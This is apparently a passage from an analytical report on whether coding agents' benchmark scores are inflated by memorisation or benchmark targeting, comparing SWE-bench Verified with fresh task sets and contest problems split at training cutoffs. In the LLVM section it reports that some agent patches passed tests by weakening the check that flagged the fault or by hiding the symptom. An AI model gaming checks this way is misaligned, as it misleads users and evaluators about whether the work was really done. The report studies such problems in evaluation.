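|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.8% | 17.3% | 29.5 |
| Disguised | 35.6% | 17.3% | 18.3 |

Disguising the repositories removed 11.2 points (38%) of the drop, and those points seem to have depended on recognising the code. In one Django task, the agent went straight to the right file when it could see the usual names and finished in 37 actions. With the disguise, it took 217 actions to find the same file and submitted the same patch.

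Rewording the issue alone did not change this model's score, but renaming the code alone lowered it by 6.4 points. This fits familiarity with the repository better than recall triggered by the issue's wording. However, a model may recognise a particular task from the names in the code, so renaming can also prevent recall of a memorised task.

The unchanged score on fresh tasks suggests that the disguise does not make every task harder. But this control is not very sensitive. If the disguise had cut the odds of solving fresh tasks by as much as it did on Verified, the model would have solved about 13 of the 110 tasks instead of 19, and chance could partly hide a difference of six tasks.

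The other 18.3 points of the drop remained when the code in both sets was disguised so that the agent could not recognise it. The obvious possible causes are that the fresh tasks were harder or faulty. This remaining drop reduces the odds of success by a factor of 2.6, about the same as the difference between GPT-4o's scores with and without human screening. However, the agent may still have used some memorised knowledge, since the disguise did not change the software's behaviour or the names of outside libraries.

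GPT-5.4-mini is a small model and took only 11 actions per task on the original Verified. DeepSeek-v4-Flash took 46 actions per task and resolved 72.8% of the tasks. The disguise lowered DeepSeek's score by 6.0 points, but Chen and colleagues did not run DeepSeek on the fresh tasks, so its drop there is unknown.

Removing suspect tasks from the old benchmark is another way to estimate the effect of exposure. *BenchChecker* (2026) did this for the top ten entries on the Verified leaderboard, and their scores fell by up to 11.8% of their original values. A drop of that size would take a model from 75% to about 66%. On Multi-SWE-bench, whose leading entries used older models, scores fell by up to 55.9%. The Verified estimate is smaller than any of the large drops above, although removing tasks also changes the mix of difficulty.

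For the strongest models of 2026, the widely quoted gaps usually come from switching to a harder benchmark. SWE-Bench Pro, for example, was designed to be harder than SWE-bench Verified, and many of its tasks were broken. *Vibe Coding* nonetheless interprets the drop in scores between the two as a measure of benchmark inflation, citing Claude Fable 5's drop from 95.0% to 80.0% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 88.6% to 69.2%. Both models' scores come from their developer.

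### When the newer tasks are easier

*CHAINSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the result depends on which fresh set the tester picks. It takes 304 bugs in 54 Python projects from SWE-bench, SWE-bench-Live, both versions of SWE-rebench and SWE-Gym, and tests whether agents can fix a series of related bugs in one codebase. Seven recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, attempted them in the same basic harness with three ways of managing long conversations.

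In the reference setup, the agent starts work on each bug with the developers' own fixes for the earlier bugs already in place. This is close to an ordinary SWE-bench task. The table gives the average over all models and configurations, excluding six series that mixed several sources.

| Source of the bugs | Resolved | Number of series |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench | 74.4% | 17 |
| SWE-Gym | 59.2% | 7 |
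| SWE-bench | 57.4% | 6 |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 56.0% | 52 |
| SWE-bench-Live | 41.4% | 12 |

With the same models and harness, scores are 16 points lower on SWE-bench-Live than on SWE-bench, but 17 points higher on SWE-rebench than on SWE-bench. Such different results are hard to attribute to training on SWE-bench, which would have raised the same baseline in both comparisons.

The comparison has serious weaknesses. Most series contain three bugs, so the SWE-bench score is based on about 18 bugs, and sampling so few gives it an error of roughly 12 points. Jin and colleagues also kept a series only if another model, Qwen3.7-Max, could solve more than half of its bugs. This removed the hardest series from every source and probably narrowed the differences between the sources.

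None of these bugs was fresh for the models by the release-date rule. The newest dates from August 2025, and the study's comparison by age uses only issues from before the model's release. SWE-rebench is a public training set, so the high score on its bugs may mean that some of the models were trained on it.

The results by age look more like what exposure to the fixes in training would produce, since older fixes have had more time to spread across the web and into training data. Models resolved 65.9% of bugs more than four years older than the model, 56.5% of those two to four years older, 53.2% of those one to two years older and 46.7% of those from the last year before its release. But the age groups also contain different projects and sources, and nobody matched them for difficulty. The 19-point difference by age is smaller than the 33-point difference between SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live,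 two collections built in much the same way.

### Fixes from before and after a release

Comparing older and newer issues within one benchmark avoids some of these problems, since the tasks share a pipeline and a harness. *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with bugs in LLVM, a widely used compiler toolkit. All the bugs come from one project, so moving to an unfamiliar repository cannot affect the result.

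The team tested models on 229 bugs from the year up to late August 2025. For each model, they compared results on bugs that LLVM's developers had fixed before its release with results on bugs fixed afterward. The later group had 14 bugs for GPT-5 and 21 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An LLVM maintainer also judged whether each patch that passed the tests was a valid repair. The table gives the percentage of all bugs in each group for which the model's patch passed the tests, and the percentage for which the maintainer also judged it valid.

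| Model and harness | Passed tests, before release | Passed tests, after release | Valid, before release | Valid, after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, mini-SWE-agent | 20.9 | 21.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5, specialised LLVM harness | 49.3 | 85.7 | 19.5 | 28.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, mini-SWE-agent | 9.1 | 9.5 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, specialised LLVM harness | 13.5 | 23.8 | 4.8 | 9.5 |

By the usual measure, both models did at least as well on bugs fixed after their release as on earlier ones. GPT-5's increase to 85.7% in the specialised harness is larger than chance would normally produce, even with only 14 tasks. Medium and hard bugs made up 5 of the 14 later bugs (36%), compared with 24% of the earlier group, although Zheng and colleagues suggest that the later group may have contained few of them.

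On the later bugs, mini-SWE-agent passed the tests for three with GPT-5 and two with Gemini, but the maintainer's review found none of the five patches valid. Some patches in the study passed by weakening the check that had reported the fault, while others suppressed the symptom without fixing its cause. In the specialised harness, the valid share still rose for both models, but the later groups contained only four valid patches from GPT-5 and two from Gemini.

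With so few bugs, the mini-SWE-agent result for GPT-5 is compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 51%. Splitting by release date also weakens the test for memorisation, because many of the bugs in the earlier group may be newer than the model's training data.

*DoGBench* (2026) tests whether agents can write the user documentation that a code change requires, and scores the quality of the text. Its comparison has larger groups and newer models, and instead splits 205 items into those from before and after each model's published training cutoff.

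| Agent | Before cutoff | After cutoff | Change in points | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 29.4 | 27.1 | −2.2 | −9.5 to 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 34.6 | 30.9 | −3.7 | −12.8 to 5.3 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 42.9 | 40.9 | −2.0 | −9.0 to 7.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 44.3 | 44.0 | −0.3 | −6.6 to 6.7 |

All four agents did slightly worse after the cutoff, but they worked on the same items, so the four results are not independent. Every interval includes zero. The intervals rule out a fall of 20 points or more on this kind of work, but not a fall of 5 points.

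Resolved rates and quality scores can also miss signs of memorization. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) compares mini-SWE-agent's patches for Linux kernel crashes that developers fixed before and after the end of January 2025. The two groups needed fixes of similar size, with one to five changed lines in 42% of the earlier cases and 47% of the later ones. Yet for the earlier crashes, the agent's patches were more often nearly identical to the developers'. A test that only checks whether a patch works would count a copied fix the same as an original one.

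These before-and-after comparisons test whether models benefit from having seen particular fixes. They cannot detect familiarity with the task format, which helps equally on tasks from before and after the date.

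## Which models drop most

In February 2026, the SWE-bench and SWE-rebench teams tested eight of the same models, using settings that the models' developers had not chosen. In SWE-bench's "Bash Only" comparison, every model attempts the 500 Verified tasks through mini-SWE-agent with only a command line. SWE-rebench ran its standard harness on 57 tasks from that month.

### Eight models on both sets

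The fresh scores below come from the SWE-rebench leaderboard. For Bash Only, Willison's chart and gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026) match for the leading models. From Claude Sonnet 4.5 down, the chart's labels seem to be off by one bar, so the table uses gu-log's figures, which differ from the chart's by at most 1.4 points. Tabbit also lists 70% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

Scores are in percent and drops in percentage points. Open-weight models are models whose weights anyone can download. The last column repeats the comparison using Verified scores from Vals AI's SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, an independent run that also used mini-SWE-agent.

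| Model | Weights | Verified | Fresh | Drop | Drop minus Opus 4.6's | Same, with Vals AI's Verified scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Closed | 75.8 | 52.5 | 23.3 | +13.0 | +9.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Open | 75.8 | 54.6 | 21.2 | +10.9 | +6.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 70.8 | 58.5 | 12.3 | +2.0 | −1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 71.4 | 60.0 | 11.4 | +1.1 | −2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 75.6 | 65.3 | 10.3 | 0 | 0 |
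| GLM-5 | Open | 72.8 | 62.8 | 10.0 | −0.3 | −4.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | 70.0 | 60.9 | 9.1 | −1.2 | −6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 72.8 | 64.4 | 8.4 | −1.9 | −1.5 |

Six of the eight models dropped by 8 to 12 points, and the other two dropped by about twice as much. Each drop compares scores from two different harnesses, so the differences between models are more informative than the drops themselves.

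Changing the harness can also distort those differences. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*, an aggregator's table, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 68.4% in mini-SWE-agent and 76.0% in SWE-agent, while Qwen3-Coder-Next scores 71.1% and 70.6%. The harness alone therefore shifted the gap between the two models by about 8 points.

The measured drop also depends on the harness version. Tabbit points out that the SWE-bench leaderboard lists DeepSeek-V3.2 at both 70% and 60%, from different versions of mini-SWE-agent. SWE-bench warns against comparing results from versions 1 and 2, because version 2 has the model issue commands as structured tool calls, while version 1 extracted them from the model's text. A reader who used the 60% score would conclude that DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly better on fresh tasks than on Verified.

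### Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5

Reasoning effort could explain part of these two models' large drops. Their Bash Only entries are marked "high reasoning", but SWE-rebench lists no effort setting for either. If SWE-rebench ran them at lower effort, that would reduce their fresh scores and exaggerate the drops. However, GPT-5.2 ran at high effort on Verified and medium on the fresh tasks, and it dropped least.

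The interface hints that SWE-rebench added in February are a less likely cause. Every model received the same function names and descriptions on the same tasks, and the hints should have raised scores on the fresh tasks. They could have widened the gap only if other models used them better.

Chance is harder to rule out. Opus 4.6's lead over Gemini 3 Flash on the fresh tasks is about seven tasks, and its lead over MiniMax M2.5 is about six. If all eight models had the same true drop, with a sampling error of 6 points in each fresh score and a correlation of 0.5 to 0.8 between models' results, their measured drops would typically span 8 to 13 points. The drops in the table span 15 points, which would be surprising if the correlation was near 0.8 but unremarkable if it was near 0.5. SWE-rebench's published totals don't show which value is closer to the actual correlation.

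AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results* overlooks this kind of error. It reports that the top six models are within 1.3 points of one another on Verified but span nearly six points on SWE-rebench, and it treats the wider gap as a clue to how some models got their scores. On the same assumptions, the scores of six equally good models would typically span 7 to 11 points on 57 tasks.

Results from other batches of tasks are clearer for MiniMax than for Gemini. MiniMax M2.5 scored 39.6% on SWE-rebench's 48 January tasks. Its drop was 12.3 points larger than Opus 4.6's, close to the 10.9-point difference in February. Luck alone is unlikely to produce such a difference in two separate batches, though the same mismatch between harnesses could affect both.

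Gemini 3 Flash did well in an earlier SWE-rebench batch, from December 2025, scoring 57.6% against 56.5% for the larger Gemini 3 Pro. It also led Pro on Bash Only, by 75.8% to 74.2%, so its drop between the two benchmarks was only half a point larger than Pro's. Flash came out that month, so some of the tasks may be older than the model, but its developer is unlikely to have trained on fixes so recent.

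Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, a benchmark with a different format, supports the February ranking. It tests agents on questions about how a codebase works. Excluding GPT-5.4, which ran at different effort levels, six models have both a mini-SWE-agent score on SWE Atlas and a February score on SWE-rebench.

| Model | Verified (Vals AI) | Fresh tasks, February | SWE Atlas questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2 | 65.3 | 30.0 |
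| GLM-5 | 71.4 | 62.8 | 20.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8 | 62.3 | 13.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70.0 | 58.5 | 13.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 74.2 | 54.6 | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0 | 52.5 | 8.2 |

The two newer benchmarks rank the six models in the same order, while Verified puts MiniMax M2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash above GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. Some neighbouring SWE Atlas scores are too close to separate, so the perfect match is partly luck. Still, it suggests that Verified overstates how well MiniMax M2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash do other coding work, relative to the other models. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* also reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved 5% of DeepSWE's long feature-building tasks, while GPT-5.5 solved 70%.

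This pattern could come from environment targeting, but also from memorised tasks or from honest training that concentrated on short bug fixes.

### Do Chinese models drop more?

MindStudio's *What Is the SWE-Rebench Benchmark?* claims that Chinese models lose much more than Western ones on fresh tasks, and suggests that overlap between their training data and the benchmark is the reason. The article has no table of scores, but SWE-rebench's January results make a reasonable case for the claim. AI-RADAR and Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)* reported those results. (Wizwand's 52.9% for Opus 4.6 is actually the score in Claude Code, so the comparison here uses 51.7% from the standard harness.)

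The three Chinese models with January scores dropped sharply from their Bash Only scores: GLM-5 by 30.7 points, Kimi K2.5 by 32.9 and MiniMax M2.5 by 36.2. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 dropped 22 to 24 points, which is 10 fewer on average.

Adding two more American models weakens the case. Gemini 3 Pro dropped 27.5 points in January and Claude Opus 4.5 dropped 33.0, more than either GLM-5 or Kimi K2.5. Most of the contrast also disappeared in February, when the difference between the group averages for the original six models fell to 4.5 points, nearly all of it due to MiniMax. With Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 included, the four closed American models dropped 13.4 points on average and the four open Chinese models 13.2.

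The old limit of 80 steps may have contributed to the January contrast. SWE-rebench noted in October that GLM-4.6 reached the limit about twice as often as its predecessor. In February, without the limit, DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged about 84 turns per task, so the old limit would have cut off many of its attempts. Removing the limit could help explain why GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 gained more than Opus 4.6 between the two batches, although the tasks and other parts of the method also changed.

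Vals AI's Verified scores allow a comparison of more models. The next table shows the drop, in points, from those scores to scores on SWE-rebench's February tasks for 17 models from seven developers.

| Developer | Drops of individual models | Average |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | M2.7: 21.9; M2.5: 19.6 | 20.8 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash: 22.5; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 16.5 | 19.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3 Codex: 19.8; GPT-5.2 Codex: 15.6; GPT-5.4: 15.4; GPT-5.2: 11.4 | 15.6 |
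| Anthropic | Sonnet 4.6: 16.7; Opus 4.6: 12.9; Sonnet 4.5: 10.0 | 13.2 |
| Zhipu AI | GLM-5.1: 13.7; GLM-4.7: 10.7; GLM-5: 8.6 | 11.0 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5: 11.5; Kimi K2 Thinking: 2.8 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2: 6.7 | 6.7 |

Here the nine American models drop 15.6 points on average and the eight Chinese ones 11.9, the reverse of the popular claim that Chinese models drop more. But the American models averaged 76.0% on Verified, compared with 70.4% for the Chinese models, so they had more room to drop. Their larger drop therefore isn't good evidence that American developers train more on the benchmark. GPT-5.4's drop is also overstated, because Vals AI ran it at extra-high effort and SWE-rebench ran it at medium.

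The drops vary more within each group than between the groups. Among the Chinese models, they range from 2.8 points for Kimi K2 Thinking to 21.9 for MiniMax M2.7, so a buyer can predict very little about a model's drop from the fact that it is Chinese. The drop may be easier to predict for a MiniMax model, since both of that company's models dropped by around 20 points, but both were tested on the same 57 tasks.

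Some open-weight models are not Chinese. Devstral 2, from the French company Mistral, dropped 14.0 points by the same measure, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b dropped 0.3. OpenAI's model scored only 33.6% on Verified, so its small drop is little reason to recommend it.

Contamination isn't confined to one country either. OpenAI's examples of contaminated knowledge of Verified tasks came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all closed American models. Of the eight models in the table, GPT-5.2 has the smallest drop and Gemini 3 Flash the largest.

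### Harder tasks, smaller models and longer runs

Harder tasks could cause unequal drops without any targeting if some models handle them much worse than others. Vals AI's results allow a rough check because they group Verified's tasks by how long a human engineer would need. About 39% take less than 15 minutes, 52% take 15 minutes to an hour, and 9% take more than an hour.

If 20% of the fresh tasks were of the first kind, 40% were of the second and 40% took one to four hours, Opus 4.6 would score 65.2% at its Verified success rates for each group. That is almost exactly its real fresh score. The table shows the other models' scores calculated with the same mix.

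| Model | Expected with the harder mix | Actual fresh score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.2 | 65.3 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 64.4 | +2.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61.6 | 52.5 | −9.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 61.0 | 54.6 | −6.4 |
| GLM-5 | 58.8 | 62.8 | +4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.8 | 60.0 | +4.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 55.8 | 58.5 | +2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.2 | 60.9 | +7.7 |

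A harder mix of tasks should have hurt DeepSeek-V3.2 most, since its success rate on Verified falls from 84% on the quickest tasks to 29% on tasks that take one to four hours. Gemini 3 Flash falls from 88% to 38%, so it should have finished more than 8 points ahead of DeepSeek-V3.2, but it finished 8.4 points behind. The kind of difficulty found in Verified can explain why every model dropped, but not why these two dropped so much.

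This check is rough because the one-to-four-hour group has only 42 tasks, and a model that remembers some of their fixes would look better at hard tasks than it is. A tester could ask engineers to estimate times for the fresh tasks as well, then compare the models within each time group. If Gemini 3 Flash also fell behind on the quickest tasks, difficulty would be a poor explanation for its drop.

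Model size is another possible reason for the drops. A smaller model has less room to store details of thousands of libraries, and February's 57 tasks came from 46 repositories. SWE-rebench describes Gemini 3 Flash as smaller than Gemini 3 Pro, and gu-log puts MiniMax M2.5 at 230 billion weights, of which it uses about 10 billion at a time. But Qwen3.5-27B, with 27 billion weights, scored higher on the same tasks (58.9%) than Gemini 3 Flash or MiniMax M2.5.

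The results of repeated attempts are also evidence against missing knowledge as the main reason for Gemini 3 Flash's drop. Over five runs, it solved 39 of the 57 tasks at least once, compared with 40 for Opus 4.6 and 36 for MiniMax M2.5. Its average was much lower than Opus 4.6's because it often failed tasks that it could solve on another try. A model that didn't know the libraries would probably have solved fewer tasks even with five attempts.

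Comparing fresh issues from SWE-bench's repositories with fresh issues from other repositories could separate the effect of model size from that of repository familiarity, provided that all the projects are well known. A small model should do about as well on pandas issues as on equally hard SymPy issues, but a model whose developer had concentrated on SWE-bench's repositories, which include SymPy but not pandas, should do better on the SymPy issues.

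The collection of 860 SWE-rebench tasks that Andriushchenko published includes tasks from SWE-bench's repositories and from others. Of the 100 tasks its page lists by name, eight come from SWE-bench's repositories (five from SymPy, two from Astropy and one from xarray), three come from pandas and two from SciPy. If the rest are similar, the collection has around 70 tasks from SWE-bench's repositories. That would be enough to detect a large advantage on them, although some of the tasks would be too old to count as fresh for a new model.

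Models also differ in how much text they need to have available at once. A model that fills SWE-rebench's limit of 128,000 tokens (pieces of words) may lose track of its work. Gemini 3 Flash processed a total of 1.9 million tokens per fresh task, about 45% more than Vals AI recorded on Verified. But GLM-5's total was about 50% higher on the fresh tasks than on Verified, and it had one of the smaller score drops. These totals count the same text again at every turn, so they don't show how often a model reached the limit. Running both sets of tasks with the limit doubled would test directly whether it lowers some models' scores more than others.

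The tester could look for format familiarity by comparing models with similar Verified scores on another kind of work, such as the SWE Atlas questions.

### March 2026 and after

SWE-rebench tested newer models, including GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, on its next batch, 110 tasks from March to May, according to AI-RADAR. TheWinCentral, a news site, reported that GPT-5.5 scored 58.9% at medium effort and 62.7% at extra-high effort. It doesn't name the batch, but it says GPT-5.5 solved 51 tasks in all five runs at medium effort. On February's 57 tasks, that would mean an average of at least 89%, so the scores probably come from the batch of 110.

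Vals AI measured GPT-5.5 at 82.6% on Verified in mini-SWE-agent, so its drop is 23.7 points at medium effort. That is about twice GPT-5.2's drop on the February tasks by the same measure. The newer tasks may be harder, and without GPT-5.2's score on them, we can't tell how much of the increase comes from the model.

The two Claude models in the same account are a more useful comparison because they ran on the same tasks. TheWinCentral reports that Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7, both at high effort, scored nearly the same on the fresh tasks. On Vals AI's Verified run, Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% and Opus 4.7 scored 82.0%. If these reports are right, the newer model gained 6.6 points on the old benchmark and almost nothing on the fresh tasks, so its drop is about 6.6 points larger. Sampling error on 110 tasks could hide a real gain of several points. Opus 4.8 also used about a third fewer tokens per fresh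 task, so its developer may have used some of the improvement to make the model faster and cheaper to run.

Newer open models have done well on some other tests. In August 2026, the web framework project Ruby on Rails (2026) published results from its own agent benchmark, which gives each model 63 runs. Kimi K3 scored 90%, level with Claude Fable 5 and just behind Claude Opus 5 at 92%. DeepSeek V4 Flash came last of the 12 models at 65%, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79%, although Vals AI had measured a version of V4 Flash at 88.8% on Verified, slightly above Opus 4.8. The Rails tasks don't imitate Verified, so the gaps between scores on the two benchmarks aren't drops of the kind measured above, but Chinese open-weight models again appear at both ends of the range.

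## Drops at the training cutoff in live programming contests

If a model scores lower on a fresh set of tasks than on a benchmark, the fresh tasks may simply be harder. Programming contests reduce this risk because sites such as LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces regularly publish new problems in the same format, each with a contest date. A tester can therefore compare a model's scores on problems that one site published just before and just after the model's training cutoff.

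### One series of problems, split by date

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known collection of this kind and first appeared in 2024. Each problem has a written description and a few example inputs and outputs. The model writes a program that must pass a set of hidden tests. The paper's version had 612 problems from contests held between May 2023 and August 2024. Each model wrote ten answers per problem, and its score was the share that passed every test.

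Every problem has a date, so the team could plot a model's score month by month. If a developer did not publish a training cutoff, the team used the model's release date instead.

The site, format, grading and settings stay the same on both sides of the cutoff. The problems may still get harder, but that would explain a drop at the cutoff only if it happened just as the model's training data ended. If the scores of several models with different cutoffs each drop at that model's own cutoff, harder problems are an unlikely explanation, since all the models attempted the same ones.

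A gap between two benchmarks is harder to interpret. Jain and colleagues also compared LiveCodeBench's easy problems with HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval. A DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion weights scored 60% on HumanEval+ and 26% on the easy contest problems. The 34-point gap could exist because the developer trained the model on exercises like HumanEval's, or because contest problems are a different kind of task.

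### The falls of 2023 and 2024

The largest drop was in a DeepSeek coding model with 33 billion parameters, released in September 2023. Its base version, which had not been trained to follow instructions, solved about 60% of LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none from September. Each two-month period had only about 40 LeetCode problems, but the drop is too large to be due to chance. September's problems may also have been unusually hard, since a score near zero is low even for a model that hasn't seen the problems before.

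GPT-4o scored lower on problems from after its training cutoff in late 2023. Mistral's Codestral solved 36.5% of problems from May 2023 to January 2024 and 28.3% of later ones. GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large showed no significant change.

The evidence for Claude is less clear. Jain and colleagues report that scores for a model labelled "Claude-3S" fell after April 2024, but they also list "Claude-3S" among the models whose scores stayed level. April 2024 matches the training cutoff of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the label may refer to two different models.

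Scores fell mainly on LeetCode and stayed fairly level on AtCoder. A change in settings or a general weakness at newer problems should have lowered scores on both sites, so the difference suggests that the models had seen solutions to older LeetCode problems. DeepSeek's developers had also noticed higher scores on LeetCode contests from July and August 2023, and acknowledged that contamination was possible. LeetCode could have become harder while AtCoder did not, but that would not explain why different models' scores fell at different times.

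The score drops on LeetCode also look more like a sign of memorised problems than of familiarity with the format, because familiarity should have helped just as much on new LeetCode problems. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) later used a language model to reword 400 LiveCodeBench problems without changing their solutions. On the reworded problems, GPT-4o and GPT-4 no longer showed a clear drop at the cutoff, as one would expect if the original wording had triggered recall.

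Scores have since risen substantially. On 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026) leaderboard with 90.52%. Vals AI has stopped testing new models on the benchmark because scores have saturated.

### A second model as a control

A before-and-after gap can be misleading even when all the dates are right. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) tested five leading models on forecasting questions whose outcomes became known only after the models' cutoffs. None of the models could have memorised the answers, but four did significantly better on the older half of the questions, possibly because their training data was more informative about the period just after the cutoff than about later events. A similar gap can arise in programming contests if later problems are harder.

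A second model with a different cutoff can serve as a control. This applies the difference in drops to two periods instead of two benchmarks. Suppose that two invented models attempt the same problems from before and after October 2023:

| Model | Training data ends | Before | After | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | October 2023 | 50% | 35% | 15 |
| B | January 2025 | 60% | 52% | 8 |

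Model B's training data covers both periods, so its 8-point fall estimates how much harder the problems became. That leaves 7 points of A's fall to attribute to its cutoff. Using odds gives nearly the same result. B's odds of success fell by 28%, and the same percentage drop in A's odds would have taken A to 42%, 7 points above its actual score. The tester can repeat the calculation at dates well away from both models' cutoffs, where the result should be near zero.

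Zhang and Stadie did this with LiveCodeBench problems from up to 160 days before and after each model's cutoff. The table shows how much more each model's score fell than the controls' scores did.

| Model | Cutoff | Extra fall in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 9.0 | Excludes zero |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 9.5 | Excludes zero |
| GPT-5 Mini | May 2024 | 0.5 | −5.8 to 7.2 |
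| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | July 2024 | 5.1 | −1.3 to 11.5 |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | −11.9 | −18.5 to −5.1 |
| Kimi-K2-0905 | December 2024 | −0.2 | −7.8 to 7.5 |

GPT-4o's extra fall barely changed when the researchers accounted for the mix of easy, medium and hard problems. Claude's shrank to 7.9 points, with an interval that just included zero. Neither model showed a significant extra fall at the other models' cutoffs.

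The four newer models show no clear sign of memorisation at their cutoffs. DeepSeek's extra fall was larger in April and May 2024 than at its own later cutoff. Zhang and Stadie suggest that it may have been trained on solutions to problems from that spring.

GPT-5's negative result shows that a control can fail. By the paper's formula, the control models' scores fell about 12 points more than GPT-5's, although the paper's text describes the opposite. A stronger model may lose less when problems get harder, so the controls' drop would be a poor estimate of the drop to expect from GPT-5.

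Using a much weaker model as the control can cause the opposite error, an overestimate of the drop. GPT-4o's extra fall is estimated at 14.5 to 16.8 points when the control is an older version of GPT-4, whose training data ended before any of the problems appeared. But the two models' scores did not move together closely from quarter to quarter, so that estimate is probably too high.

The researchers also tested the method on memorisation they had created. They trained two copies of an open model on the same text, except that only one copy's documents gave the outcomes of certain forecasting questions. The squared error of that copy's forecasts rose by 0.052 at the artificial cutoff, compared with 0.012 for the other copy. Only about half of the 0.052 came from remembered outcomes. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", so the copy also learned to favour "no", which made its forecasts on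 later questions worse. A drop in performance at the cutoff can therefore exaggerate the benefit of memorisation.

The LiveCodeBench problems in this study end in April 2025, before the cutoffs of many 2026 models, so the researchers tested newer models on forecasting questions. When they used other companies' models as controls, neither GPT-5.5 nor three other models with 2025 cutoffs showed a significant extra fall. GPT-5.5 did show one at its December 2025 cutoff when they compared its forecasts with those that earlier OpenAI models had made before the outcomes were known.

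### Harder contests, uncertain dates and reused problems

AI scores on programming contests can fall because setters start to use more problems that depend on spotting a key insight, even if people find the contests no harder. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected 584 problems for *LiveCodeBench Pro*, mostly while the contests were running and before solutions appeared online. They left out LeetCode because its problems were especially prone to contamination. Models did well on problems that mainly need standard techniques or step-by-step derivation, and much worse on those that depend on a key insight, as many game theory problems do.

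Human results can correct for contests that become harder for everyone. In *LiveOIBench*, Zou, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models on 403 problems from 72 contests held by 14 informatics olympiads between 2023 and 2025. They ranked each model against the human contestants in the same contest, and found little relation between a problem's date and the models' performance. But human results can't correct for a shift towards problems that are harder only for AI, so another AI model is a better control for that kind of shift.

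Difficulty also complicates results from mathematics contests. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored higher on problems from before their cutoffs, with the largest gap for Gemini. However, some contests showed a mixed or opposite pattern, and only a fifth of the problems came after Gemini's cutoff.

Researchers also disagree about when some models' training data ended. Zhang and Stadie used DeepSeek-R1 as a control with a 2025 cutoff, while *Test of Time* gives its cutoff as October 2023, the same month as GPT-4o's. If the earlier date is right, DeepSeek-R1's score could also have dropped then, and subtracting that drop would hide part of GPT-4o's. The choice of control made little difference here, since GPT-4o's extra drop was 8.6 points with DeepSeek-R1 as the only control and 9.4 with Gemini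 2.5 Pro.

A stated cutoff may also apply only to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in February 2026 with a stated cutoff of January 2025. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) points out that later training stages could have included a physics exam from July 2025. A tester can leave out problems published between the cutoff and the release, but then has to compare problems more than a year apart, which leaves more time for difficulty to change.

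Some developers report scores only on problems that came out after their training data ended. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) does this for its models, using 454 LiveCodeBench problems from August 2024 to May 2025. If the cutoff date is accurate, this should keep memorised problems out of the score, but readers can't check for a drop at the cutoff without scores on earlier problems.

New contests can also reuse old problems with a new story, which a model can solve if it remembers the solution. This raises the score after the cutoff and makes any drop look smaller. A tester should exclude a problem only if an older one has essentially the same solution, because applying a standard technique to a new problem is ordinary programming skill.

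Averaging results over several years can make a sudden drop look gradual. *InteractBench* (2026) reports no sudden change for six model configurations, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on programming problems where the solution has to request information as it runs. But each point on its graph averages all the problems from a given year onwards. Suppose a model solves 60% of the problems from each year from 2021 to 2024 and 40% of those from 2025. With equal numbers of problems each year, the graph would slope down from 56% for 2021 onwards to 50% for 2024 onwards, then reach 40% for 2025, so the 20-point drop would look more gradual.

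### What contest results can tell us about agents

Most of these problems require one short program, which a model can memorise in full. The score drops on LiveCodeBench also appeared when models saw an error message and got a second attempt, but an agent fixing a bug in a large codebase has far more to do. The contest results are good evidence that the cutoff method can detect memorised problems, but they do not measure how much memorisation helps agents.

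Like other before-and-after comparisons, the method also can't detect format familiarity, the main effect of environment targeting. The flat date trend in SWE-bench-Live therefore doesn't rule out targeting either.

### Security agents before and after the cutoff

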